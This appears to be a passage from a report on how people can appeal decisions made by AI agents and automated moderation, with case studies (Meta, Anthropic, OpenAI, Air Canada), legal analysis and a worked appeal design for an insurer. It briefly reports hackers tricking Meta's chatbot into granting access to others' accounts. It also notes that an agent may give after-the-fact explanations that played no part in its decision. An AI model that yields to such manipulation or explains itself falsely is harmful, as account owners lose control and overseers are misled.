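Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public items about agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One researcher coded what each item explained.

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| Checks before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
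| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The only clear case of contestability came from general work on designing AI that people can challenge, not from a description of a working agent. The coding rules for rollback were fairly strict. Retrying a failed task did not count, since retrying a cancellation doesn't get the room back.

These counts don't show how many agents lack an appeal route. Shi and DiFranzo chose items for their technical detail, and a company may describe its complaints process in its terms of service instead. Refunds are also largely irrelevant to a paper that tests whether an agent can book a flight. But a developer who learns from this literature will find plenty about how to make an agent act and very little about how to correct its actions. In 30 of the items, the effects on people other than the user were clear, yet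 few offered those people notice or a way to complain.

### The record an appeal needs

Most agents already keep a log for their developers. The interpreter's appeal needs a smaller set of facts, which the firm has to save when the agent acts:

| What to keep | In her case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Cancel anyone who isn't going", and who gave it | Whether the agent went beyond its instructions |
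| The data the agent saw | Last month's attendance list | Whether the data were wrong or out of date |
| Its tool calls, meaning the commands it sent to other systems | Two cancellations and an email, with times | What has to be undone, and by whom |
| The rule it applied | "Not on the list" means "not going" | Who else may have been affected |
| Versions | The model, the agent software and the firm's travel rules | Whether the cause has since been fixed |
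| The responsible company | The firm, with a contact | Who has to answer her |

The saved list and commands are much better evidence of why the agent cancelled the trip than the agent's own explanation. If the firm asks for one afterwards, the agent may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

She shouldn't get the whole log, because it contains other people's travel plans. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action one identifier and using it to produce different views of the record. An affected outsider would see only the action that involved her, the reason claimed for it, the company responsible and the available remedy. A developer could see the full sequence of commands. She also needs to receive the identifier, so the agent could include it in every cancellation message and ask the hotel and airline to pass it on.

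*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring scheme whose criteria include how detailed a system's records are, how long the organisation keeps them and whether it tracks errors. The retention period is easy to get wrong. If the interpreter discovers the cancellation three weeks later in Lisbon, a log the firm deleted after 14 days is useless to her. The firm could keep the short appeal record for a year and delete the bulky technical log sooner, unless someone complains.

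With the rule and the instruction on file, the firm can also find the other 39 cancellations in seconds and check whether anyone else joined after the list was made.

### Meta's account closures

Meta's users have already had disputes in which software both made the decision and handled the complaint. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use AI more to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It also launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram worldwide. The company promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

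Six months later, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. In The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), she said that she could reach only AI chatbots, which did not solve the problem. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) summarises further details from CBC News. Within minutes of appealing, Ault learned that Meta had closed her case and that she could not appeal again. Meta told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but did not say which rule it broke. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription with "enhanced support" and got another chatbot, which closed her request because she had reached a limit on support interactions.

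Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account. Meta has not publicly explained the closure, so nobody outside the company knows whether it was right or whether software made the decision. The appeal process was flawed either way, because she could not respond to an accusation that nobody had described to her.

Other cases show that some closures were mistakes. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success until the newspaper intervened. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, waited a week before Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could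 not request another review.

According to The Next Web, Meta says the new AI tools catch 10% more violations than human moderators do, with 13% fewer errors. Meta also says that older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. This is a fair reply to the claim that the new AI is worse at deciding whom to ban, but it doesn't show that the appeals work.

An AI that wrongly bans fewer people than human moderators do can still leave more people wrongly banned if appeals are reviewed less accurately. Suppose human moderators wrongly ban 1,000 people and AI wrongly bans 870, and half of each group appeals. Human reviewers who correct 60% of the mistakes they review would restore 300 accounts and leave 700 people wrongly banned. An automated recheck that corrects only 10% would restore about 44 accounts and leave about 826 people wrongly banned.

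An appeal that repeats the first decision process is likely to correct few mistakes. In its 2026 decision on an Instagram ban, the Oversight Board said that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, which would at least add new information to the second check. It also wants human review to take priority in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can end an account.

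More than 750 people commented on that case. Many complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, or that they could not appeal at all. People angry about a ban are the most likely to write in, so the comments don't show how common these failures are. The Board could not hear their cases either, because its rules bar individual appeals about closed accounts. Users in the European Union can try an outside dispute body, though that body often never receives the disputed post.

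### When an AI assistant shortens an appeal

An AI assistant can remove much of the work that makes people give up on appeals. Meta says its assistant usually answers in under five seconds, and can explain why the company removed a post, list the user's appeal options and track what happens next. A similar assistant could have told the homeowner with the burst pipe, at eleven at night, that her low electricity readings were the problem, asked whether she had solar panels, and put her answer in the file for a reviewer.

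The same assistant becomes an obstacle if a customer has to go through it to reach the only people who can change the decision. Ault's second chatbot closed her request without solving anything. A limit on conversations is reasonable for someone who keeps asking the same question about privacy settings. But when a customer with an open dispute reaches the limit, the system should send the case and the conversation to a human reviewer so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

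Someone who has lost access to an account may be unable to use Meta's assistant when she needs it most. Meta's *Customer support* page says the assistant is available worldwide to logged-in users. For logged-out users, Meta has started with "select cases" in the United States and Canada.

Giving the assistant more power can create a security risk. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. Global News' *Meta says hackers can no longer access accounts through its AI chatbot* reports that the hackers tricked the chatbot into giving them access to other people's accounts, and that Meta says it has fixed the problem. Human support staff also fall for such tricks, but a hacker who finds a way to fool a chatbot can repeat it thousands of times.

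Meta could give its assistant only powers that are of little use to a hacker. The assistant could stop the deletion of photographs, record the appeal and send it to a reviewer, but Meta would return the account only after a stronger identity check. If a hacker made the request, the company would only have kept some data for longer. A genuine user whose appeal succeeded could still recover her photographs.

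Meta reports that most people who gave feedback on the assistant had a positive experience, but many of them presumably wanted to reset a password or change a setting. A better measure for appeals would be the share of people with closed accounts who got an answer from someone able to reopen their account. The company should also count the disputes that ended in the chat and recheck a sample of them.

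### AI companies' own bans

AI companies also close their customers' accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals for its AI model Claude and other products in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures below come from the company's *Platform Security* (2025) and a later edition of Anthropic's report.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
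|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The rate was somewhat higher in the half-year missing from the table, at about five appeals per 100 bans, based on figures in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

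Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Faster enforcement may have caught more innocent people, or Anthropic's reviewers may have become more thorough or more generous. The mix of bans may also have changed, since the company closes accounts for several reasons, including use from a country it doesn't serve. The last column is approximate because some appeals arrive in one period and are answered in the next.

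The low appeal rate is just as hard to interpret. Many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open new ones instead of appealing. But about 11 million bans in early 2026 drew no appeal, and if 1% of them were wrong, about 110,000 people lost their accounts by mistake and didn't appeal. That is more than twice the number who got a ban overturned. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the reasons for its bans and rechecking a random sample of those that nobody appealed.

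According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If a hacker has taken over the account, its owner may be unable to log in. Customers banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data. This interim relief is valuable because losing months of work can hurt more than losing the service, and downloading old conversations creates little new risk.

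OpenAI publishes data on complaints from EU users in standard spreadsheets. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts some warnings as suspensions, so dividing complaints by suspensions would not give the appeal rate for people who lost their accounts.

OpenAI's mass suspension of accounts on 5 July 2026 also shows how an individual appeal can go wrong during a general failure. OpenAI reported that it had resolved the problem for the affected accounts. A reply to one user in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on the company's forum, says that the user's appeal may have been processed before the fix and that any account still suspended probably needs individual review. A company that discovers such a fault should reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault existed, without making people apply again.

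### What existing law offers

Companies cannot easily avoid responsibility for what their software tells customers. After a death in the family in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline then refused the discount because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

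The ruling does not bind other courts, and unlike the interpreter, Moffatt had relied on a false statement and had a screenshot of it. The interpreter received no statement from the travel agent, so she would need a different claim, such as breach of her contract with the engineering firm. The principle still helps her, because the firm would struggle to argue that the agent was separate from the firm.

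Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It lets individuals cancel the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a term that covers quite simple software. Suppose a woman types 100 chairs instead of 10 into a shop's automated order system, and the system gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can cancel the order if she tells the shop promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and hasn't used or benefited from them.

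This rule gives shops a good reason to add a confirmation step, but it protects people only from their own mistakes. If a customer's personal AI agent orders 100 chairs in error, the customer did not make the mistake, and the shop's system may have worked correctly. The customer would have to rely on ordinary contract law, and the same Act allows software to form a contract even when no human reviewed what it did.

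American bank customers have stronger interim relief under federal Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A bank generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed money within those ten days, although it may hold back up to $50 if it suspects an unauthorised transfer. Some cases, including debit card purchases in shops, can take 90 days. If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back, but it must explain its findings and let the customer ask for the documents it relied on.

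Provisional credit makes the bank carry most of the cost of a slow investigation, whereas British claimants often wait for an appeal without the disputed benefit. But a dishonest customer can spend the credit and disappear. That risk is easier to accept for a $200 payment than for a $20,000 one, so an organisation that copied the rule might cap the credit. Provisional credit also works only for financial losses, so it could pay for the interpreter's new flight but would not get her the panel job back.

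Regulation E also fits AI agents poorly. A customer who gives her card to another person generally cannot dispute that person's payments as unauthorised until she has told the bank to stop accepting them. A bank might treat an AI agent that bought the wrong thing the same way, but it is unsettled whether software counts as a person under this rule.

Card networks have begun to identify purchases by agents. Under programmes that Visa and Mastercard launched in 2025, an approved agent pays with a token that replaces the card number. The customer can restrict the token, for example with a spending limit. This helps to show which agent paid and whether it stayed within its limits, but not who should bear the loss when an agent has permission to pay but buys the wrong thing.

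Suppose a customer asks her agent for a refundable ticket and it buys a non-refundable one. The airline delivered what the agent ordered, so it has a strong case for keeping the money. The company that supplied the agent made the mistake, but an ordinary card dispute runs between the customer's bank and the airline's. So her complaint has to go to the supplier, which needs its own appeal channel and a saved copy of her instruction.

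## A worked design for an AI agent's appeal channel

A company that uses an AI agent has to decide how to find the agent's mistakes and how much staff time to spend correcting them. Suppose an insurer's agent refuses 100,000 household claims a month, 6,000 of them wrongly. The insurer could wait for customers to appeal, check the agent's doubtful decisions itself, or look for faults that affect many customers at once.

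### Two frameworks for the design

The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort systems for challenging decisions along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. One axis runs from standards to rules. A standard says only that people may challenge a decision and leaves the details to whoever runs the system, while a rule fixes matters such as notice and deadlines in advance. The other axis runs from procedure to substance. A procedural system tells people how to object, and a substantive one also gives them grounds on which to object. For the insurer, the four combinations might read like this:

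| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "You may challenge our decision." | "You may challenge an unfair decision." |
| Rule | "You may appeal within six months, and we will answer within 14 days." | The same, plus "We will not treat low electricity use alone as proof that your home was empty." |

The insurer should generally choose the bottom right. If the right to appeal is vague, the company fills in the details, and it saves money if they make appealing awkward. But no list of grounds is complete, and the insurer may never have thought of solar panels before it launched the agent. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which presents recommendations from a workshop on AI in American government, sensibly recommends letting people raise anything relevant to the legal standard, even if the automated process never considered it. For the insurer, that means anything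 that bears on whether the policy covers the loss.

The second framework is Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 3*. Under this principle, a grievance mechanism outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. A company that helps run the mechanism should also consult the people who will use it and try to settle disputes through dialogue.

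Some of these words are fairly specific. "Predictable" requires a known procedure, an approximate time for each stage and a way to check that the company carries out the decision. "Equitable" requires reasonable access to information and advice. The official commentary adds that a company cannot legitimately be the sole judge of a complaint against itself, so an independent body should rule if dialogue fails.

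However, none of the eight criteria includes a number. An insurer could run a free, prompt and courteous appeals service, refer unresolved disputes to an independent body and still leave most of its wrong refusals in place.

### Three ways to spend reviewers' time

**Appeals on request.** Suppose 10% of wrongly refused customers appeal, and so do 5% of correctly refused customers. That gives 600 appeals against wrong refusals and 4,700 against correct ones. Reviewers spend half an hour on each appeal and overturn 80% of the wrong refusals they see, or 480. They spend about 89% of their time on refusals that were correct.

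**Automatic review.** Staff check the fifth of refusals that the agent was least certain about, whether or not the customer objects. Suppose these 20,000 cases include 3,000 wrong refusals, half of the total. Reviewers spend 15 minutes on each case and catch 70% of the wrong refusals, or 2,100.

For a **random audit**, staff draw 1,000 refusals at random and spend an hour on each, telephoning the customer if necessary. They should find about 60 wrong refusals if they miss none. Suppose about 20 of these occurred because the agent treats low electricity use as proof of an empty house. Over the whole month, this fault has produced 2,000 wrong refusals. The insurer finds them in its records, and staff reopen and correct them all, spending 15 minutes on each.

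| | Appeals | Automatic review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 5,300 | 20,000 | 1,000, then 2,000 |
| Staff hours | 2,650 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 480 | 2,100 | 2,000 |
| Share of all wrong refusals | 8% | 35% | 33% |
| Hours per correction | 5.5 | 2.4 | 0.75 |

For simplicity, the audit column leaves out the 40 or so other errors in the sample, which staff would also correct. It also leaves out the audit's largest benefit, which is that if the insurer repairs the fault, it will make about 2,000 fewer wrong refusals every month afterwards.

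Each method misses different cases. Appeals miss everyone who doesn't know about them, expects to lose or is too busy. Automatic review misses errors that the agent makes confidently, probably including the one in the burst-pipe case, where the homeowner's very low readings looked like clear evidence of an empty house. The audit misses one-off mistakes and rare faults. A fault behind 100 wrong refusals would appear in the sample only once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

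### What changes the ranking

The order depends on a few assumptions, and the insurer can't know in advance whether they are true:

| Method | Changed assumption | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1% of customers with correct refusals appeal, instead of 5% | 1.6 |
| Appeals | 40% of customers with wrong refusals appeal, instead of 10% | 1.8 |
| Automatic review | The least certain fifth contains only a fifth of the errors | 6.0 |
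| Automatic review | Reviewers catch 30% of the errors, instead of 70% | 5.6 |
| Audit | Staff have to check 8,000 claims to find the 2,000 wrong refusals | 1.5 |
| Audit | The errors have no common cause | 16.7 |

Appeals become more efficient than automatic review if fewer than about 1.8% of customers with correct refusals appeal. A clear explanation of the refusal would reduce these appeals, because customers who can see that the insurer is right have less reason to object. AI writing tools tend to increase them by making a weak appeal almost effortless to write.

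Automatic review beats appeals as long as the least certain fifth of decisions contains more than about 22% of the errors. This condition is easy to meet if the agent's certainty predicts its errors even slightly. The insurer can check by comparing the error rates of confident and uncertain refusals in the random sample. A greater danger is that reviewers with 15 minutes per case will simply accept the agent's answer, which Green warns people often do.

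The audit is the riskiest method. It costs very little per correction if it uncovers a common fault and far more than the other methods if it doesn't. But even in a month when it finds no common fault, the insurer learns how many refusals are wrong, which it can't learn from either of the other methods.

If the insurer uses all three methods, and the errors behind the common fault are otherwise typical, the combined result is:

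| | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|
| At the start | 6,000 |
| Corrected after the audit | 2,000 |
| Corrected by automatic review | 1,400 |
| Corrected on appeal | 208 |
| Still wrong | 2,392 |

The later figures are lower because the methods catch some of the same errors. Together, the methods correct about 60% of the wrong refusals and take roughly 9,000 hours, or a little over five minutes for every refusal the agent makes. An insurer that has saved far more than five minutes per claim by using an agent can't easily argue that it can't spare this time.

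### Individual appeals or better systems

Appeals account for 208 of the 3,608 corrections but more than a quarter of the hours. Figures like these fit the legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Huq is writing about governments, but most of his reasoning applies to the insurer too.

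Huq doubts that human review reduces the total number of mistakes. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. When probation officers overrode a risk score, predictions became less accurate. He also expects wealth and education to affect who appeals, and some people to win with false information. Correcting individual cases may even delay repairs to a bad system by making it more tolerable.

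The evidence on sentencing and probation is less relevant to the homeowner's claim. A probation officer who overrides a score is guessing what someone will do, usually from much the same information as the software. The homeowner knows whether she was at home, and she has solar panels that the agent did not know about. Huq acknowledges that people hold useful private information, but argues that reviewers can't easily distinguish honest customers from dishonest ones.

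That reply can be tested on the insurer. If reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of the correct refusals they see, appeals produce 480 corrections and 235 undeserved payments, while automatic review produces 2,100 corrections and 850 undeserved payments. Both still reduce the number of mistakes. That benefit disappears when reviewers wrongly reverse about 10% of correct refusals under appeals, or about 12% under automatic review. Huq's concern is therefore realistic for careless reviewers, although a mistaken payment usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal.

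Huq's example from Michigan supports human review more than he acknowledges. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of these accusations were false, according to Psyche. Where staff worked with the system, about 44% were false. Huq calls that not much better than flipping a coin, but it is about half the error rate of the software alone. The two groups of cases may have differed, however. Huq is right that individual appeals are a hopeless response to a system that is wrong this often, and Michigan needed to switch MiDAS off.

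Defenders of appeals also argue that appeals protect people's dignity and give them a voice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* holds that accuracy alone does not make people accept a decision, because they also care whether someone had the right to make it, gave reasons and would listen to a challenge. Huq answers that a hurried official can be more humiliating than a computer, and that welfare claimants might prefer software that doesn't judge them. People surely differ on this, so the insurer could let customers choose between a conversation and a written appeal.

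A better reason to keep appeals is that an audit gives the homeowner no way to have her own claim reopened. If the sample misses the fault that led to her claim being refused, she can only hope that a later one finds it, whereas an appeal obliges somebody to look at her evidence now. Kaminski and Urban therefore want an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems.

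Appeals can also reveal faults faster than the audit. If 10% of the 2,000 customers affected by the electricity fault file appeals, reviewers will see the fault 200 times in a month, compared with about 20 times in the audit's random sample. The insurer only has to record why each appeal succeeded and count the reasons. But suppose the fault mainly affects customers who struggle to read the refusal letter, and only one in 1,000 of them appeals. Reviewers will then see two cases and probably treat both as isolated mistakes, while the audit will still find about 20. Huq's argument is most convincing here, because the insurer cannot rely on appeals to reveal errors among people who rarely appeal.

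### When an audit corrects nothing

A system-wide check can fail too. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from former soldiers over their benefits. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for a "quality review". Full-time staff lawyers read each selected draft and, if they found a legal error, sent the judge a memo so it could be corrected before the decision went out.

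The random selection created a natural experiment, because the reviewed cases should otherwise have been like the rest. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare outcomes across nearly 600,000 cases. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed further or courts reversed the Board.

Ho and colleagues found that the programme's design probably caused this, because the Board also used the programme to measure its own accuracy. Every error the lawyers recorded made the published score worse, so the Board looked better if they found fewer. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

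The Board increased its output by 62% in 2018 and reported that 94% of that year's decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* disputes the 94% figure. Even if it were true, about 5,100 of the year's 85,288 decisions would have contained legal errors. The insurer's agent is also 94% accurate in its refusals, and it wrongly turns away 6,000 customers a month.

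The Board's lawyers corrected only the drafts they read, whereas nearly all of the insurer's gain comes from tracing a common cause and reopening other claims. The experiment therefore shows that an organisation can spend years checking random cases without improving them, but not that an audit like the insurer's would fail. When GAO, the federal audit office, looked at the Board's later quality programme, the Board was checking a random sample of drafts every month but had not fully assessed why common errors occurred.

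To avoid the Board's conflict of interest, an insurer should credit its own staff for every fault they find and repair, but have an outside auditor estimate the error rate. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* similarly recommends combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management, since none has worked well enough alone.

### AI systems as reviewers

Most of the cost in these calculations is human time, so the insurer will want to know whether a second AI system could review the appeals. Huq's argument supports using one if it makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) also argues that the quality of a decision matters more than who makes it, and suggests that people's preference for human decisions may fade.

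AI could be very useful for finding cases that deserve a human's attention. Suppose a second system reads all 100,000 refusals and flags half of the wrong ones (3,000) and 5% of the correct ones (4,700). Staff then spend 15 minutes checking each of the 7,700 flagged claims and catch 70% of the errors. That corrects 2,100 refusals in 1,925 hours, the same number as automatic review in less than half the time.

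The gain depends on the second system making different mistakes from the first. If it shares many of the agent's assumptions, including those about electricity readings, and flags only 10% of the wrong refusals, staff correct 420 refusals in 1,325 hours, which is worse than automatic review. The insurer can test for this before relying on the second system by giving it past refusals that appeals and audits have shown to be wrong.

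Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't decide appeals against their own decisions, because these disputes are partly about norms. According to work he cites, whoever does decide an appeal must have access to the reasons that are supposed to justify the original decision and the authority to act on those reasons.

An AI reviewer could meet both conditions if a company gave it the files and the power to pay. Huq's 2020 view that machines are unsuited to ethical judgements concerned tools that predicted from past data. Current models can read the homeowner's letter and respond to her argument, so the technical objection is considerably weaker now. The objection about authority is as strong as before, because an insurer that chooses the model, writes its instructions and can replace it when it pays too many claims is still judging its own case.

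A cautious insurer might let an AI reviewer grant appeals but never reject them. This would help customers with clear cases, who could be paid the same day, but it would save little work. If the AI granted 300 of the 600 good appeals and mistakenly granted 100 of the weak ones, staff would still have to read 4,900 of the 5,300 appeals. Letting the AI reject the 4,700 weak appeals would save much more work, so companies will be under constant pressure to allow it. The insurer must also limit the value of the appeals the AI can grant, because customers will soon learn which phrases tend to persuade it.

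The best-known real example comes from arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes argued only on documents, according to AAA-ICDR (2025). They trained it on arbitrators' reasoning in past construction cases.

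In the process Mayer Brown (2025) describes, the AI summarises the evidence and arguments, and each party checks the summary and sends corrections. The AI then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before it becomes final. Any appeal channel would benefit from having the parties check the summary. The homeowner would notice immediately if it left out her solar panels, and could report the omission in a minute.

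The evidence on results is thin. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) give projected savings of 20–35% in time and 30–50% in cost, but these figures don't measure whether the decisions are right. The law firm Aceris Law observes that the assurances of fairness rest largely on confidence in the institution rather than independent scrutiny. It also reported plans to extend the service to insurance disputes in 2026. In May, KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) still described the service as limited to a narrow set of cases.

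Human approval can also become a formality here. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports on an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. It raises the question of how anyone would notice this in an award without obvious errors such as invented sources. A losing party would need to know what the arbitrator read and changed, which is a good reason to save the AI's draft alongside the final decision.

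Two building firms can choose an AI arbitrator together, and neither controls it, but the homeowner has no such choice in her appeal if her insurer provides the only reviewer. For small claims, an AI reviewer run by an independent body, with a human available on request, would be much easier to defend than one run by the insurer.

### The specification

These are reasonable starting terms for the insurer, which it should adjust after a few months of results:

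| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Notice | On the day of the refusal, give the decisive fact, the policy term and how to appeal online, by telephone or by letter |
| Customer's deadline | Six months, with extensions for illness or another good reason |
| Insurer's deadline | Two working days if the home is unsafe or unusable, otherwise 14 days |
| Interim relief | Up to €500 for emergency repairs while an urgent appeal is pending |
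| Reviewer | A trained employee outside the team that runs the agent, with power to pay the claim |
| Record | The data, rule, software version and agent's certainty, kept for at least a year and until any appeal ends |
| Escalation | An independent body whose decision binds the insurer but not the customer |
| Payment | Within seven days of a successful appeal |

**Deadlines.** At half an hour each, 5,300 appeals need about 19 full-time reviewers, assuming each works 140 hours a month. If the insurer hires ten, it will miss the 14-day limit within weeks. When the insurer misses the deadline, the customer should be able to go straight to the independent body, as British bank customers can after eight weeks, and the insurer should pay for the review. Staff should sort appeals by urgency on the day they arrive.

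**Interim relief.** Most appeals in this example are weak, so an automatic €500 payment would go mainly to customers who later lose. A reviewer should briefly check each appeal first and pay if it is plausible and the damage is getting worse. The insurer should treat most of this money as spent, since recovering it from someone with a flooded kitchen would be slow and unkind. An agent that closes accounts or stops benefits needs a stronger rule. The account or payment should continue during the appeal unless a named employee records a specific danger.

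**The reviewer.** *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator of an AI system should have to prove that a decision was fair. So if the reviewer can't tell who is right, the insurer should pay, at least for modest claims. The insurer should not benefit if it has lost the record. An AI assistant can summarise the file for the reviewer, as long as the customer sees the summary and can correct it.

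**Escalation.** The insurer upholds 4,820 refusals a month after review, and 120 of them are wrong. If the independent body charges €700 a case and corrects 80% of these errors, automatically forwarding every upheld refusal to it would cost about €3.4 million a month, or €35,000 per correction. This estimate ignores the chance that the insurer would review more carefully if it knew an outsider would check. Even so, the insurer should automatically forward only claims above a threshold, perhaps €2,000, and those where someone's home is at risk. In other cases, the customer should be able to send the existing file to the independent body with one click or phone call. The customer should keep the right to go to court at every stage.

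Customers should also be able to appeal together. Diakopoulos notes that groups can gather more information than individuals and keep up pressure for longer. A consumer organisation that hears from six customers with solar panels could bring one appeal against the electricity rule. The independent body could then require the insurer to reopen every refusal based on the rule.

**Testing before launch.** Lawfare recommends testing appeal features on realistic cases before an agency starts using a system. The insurer could send 200 old claims through the whole process, including some it knows were wrongly refused. It should ask ordinary customers to write the appeals using only the refusal letters. If most of them dispute the wrong point, the letters need rewriting. Companies that buy an agent from a supplier should put access to the records in the contract, so that the supplier can't later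 call them a trade secret.

**Figures to publish.** Every quarter, the insurer should publish:

- the number of refusals and appeals, and the appeals that succeeded, failed or remained open
- the typical waiting time and the time within which it answered 90% of appeals
- the share of successful customers it paid on time
- the estimated number of wrong refusals, from a random sample drawn and checked by an outside auditor
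- each common fault it found, how many claims it reopened and how many of those customers it paid
- how many appeals an AI system decided without a human.

The estimate should come with its margin of error. If the auditor finds 60 wrong refusals in a sample of 1,000, the true monthly number is probably between 4,500 and 7,500. The insurer can divide its total number of corrections by this estimate to show roughly what share of its mistakes it corrects.
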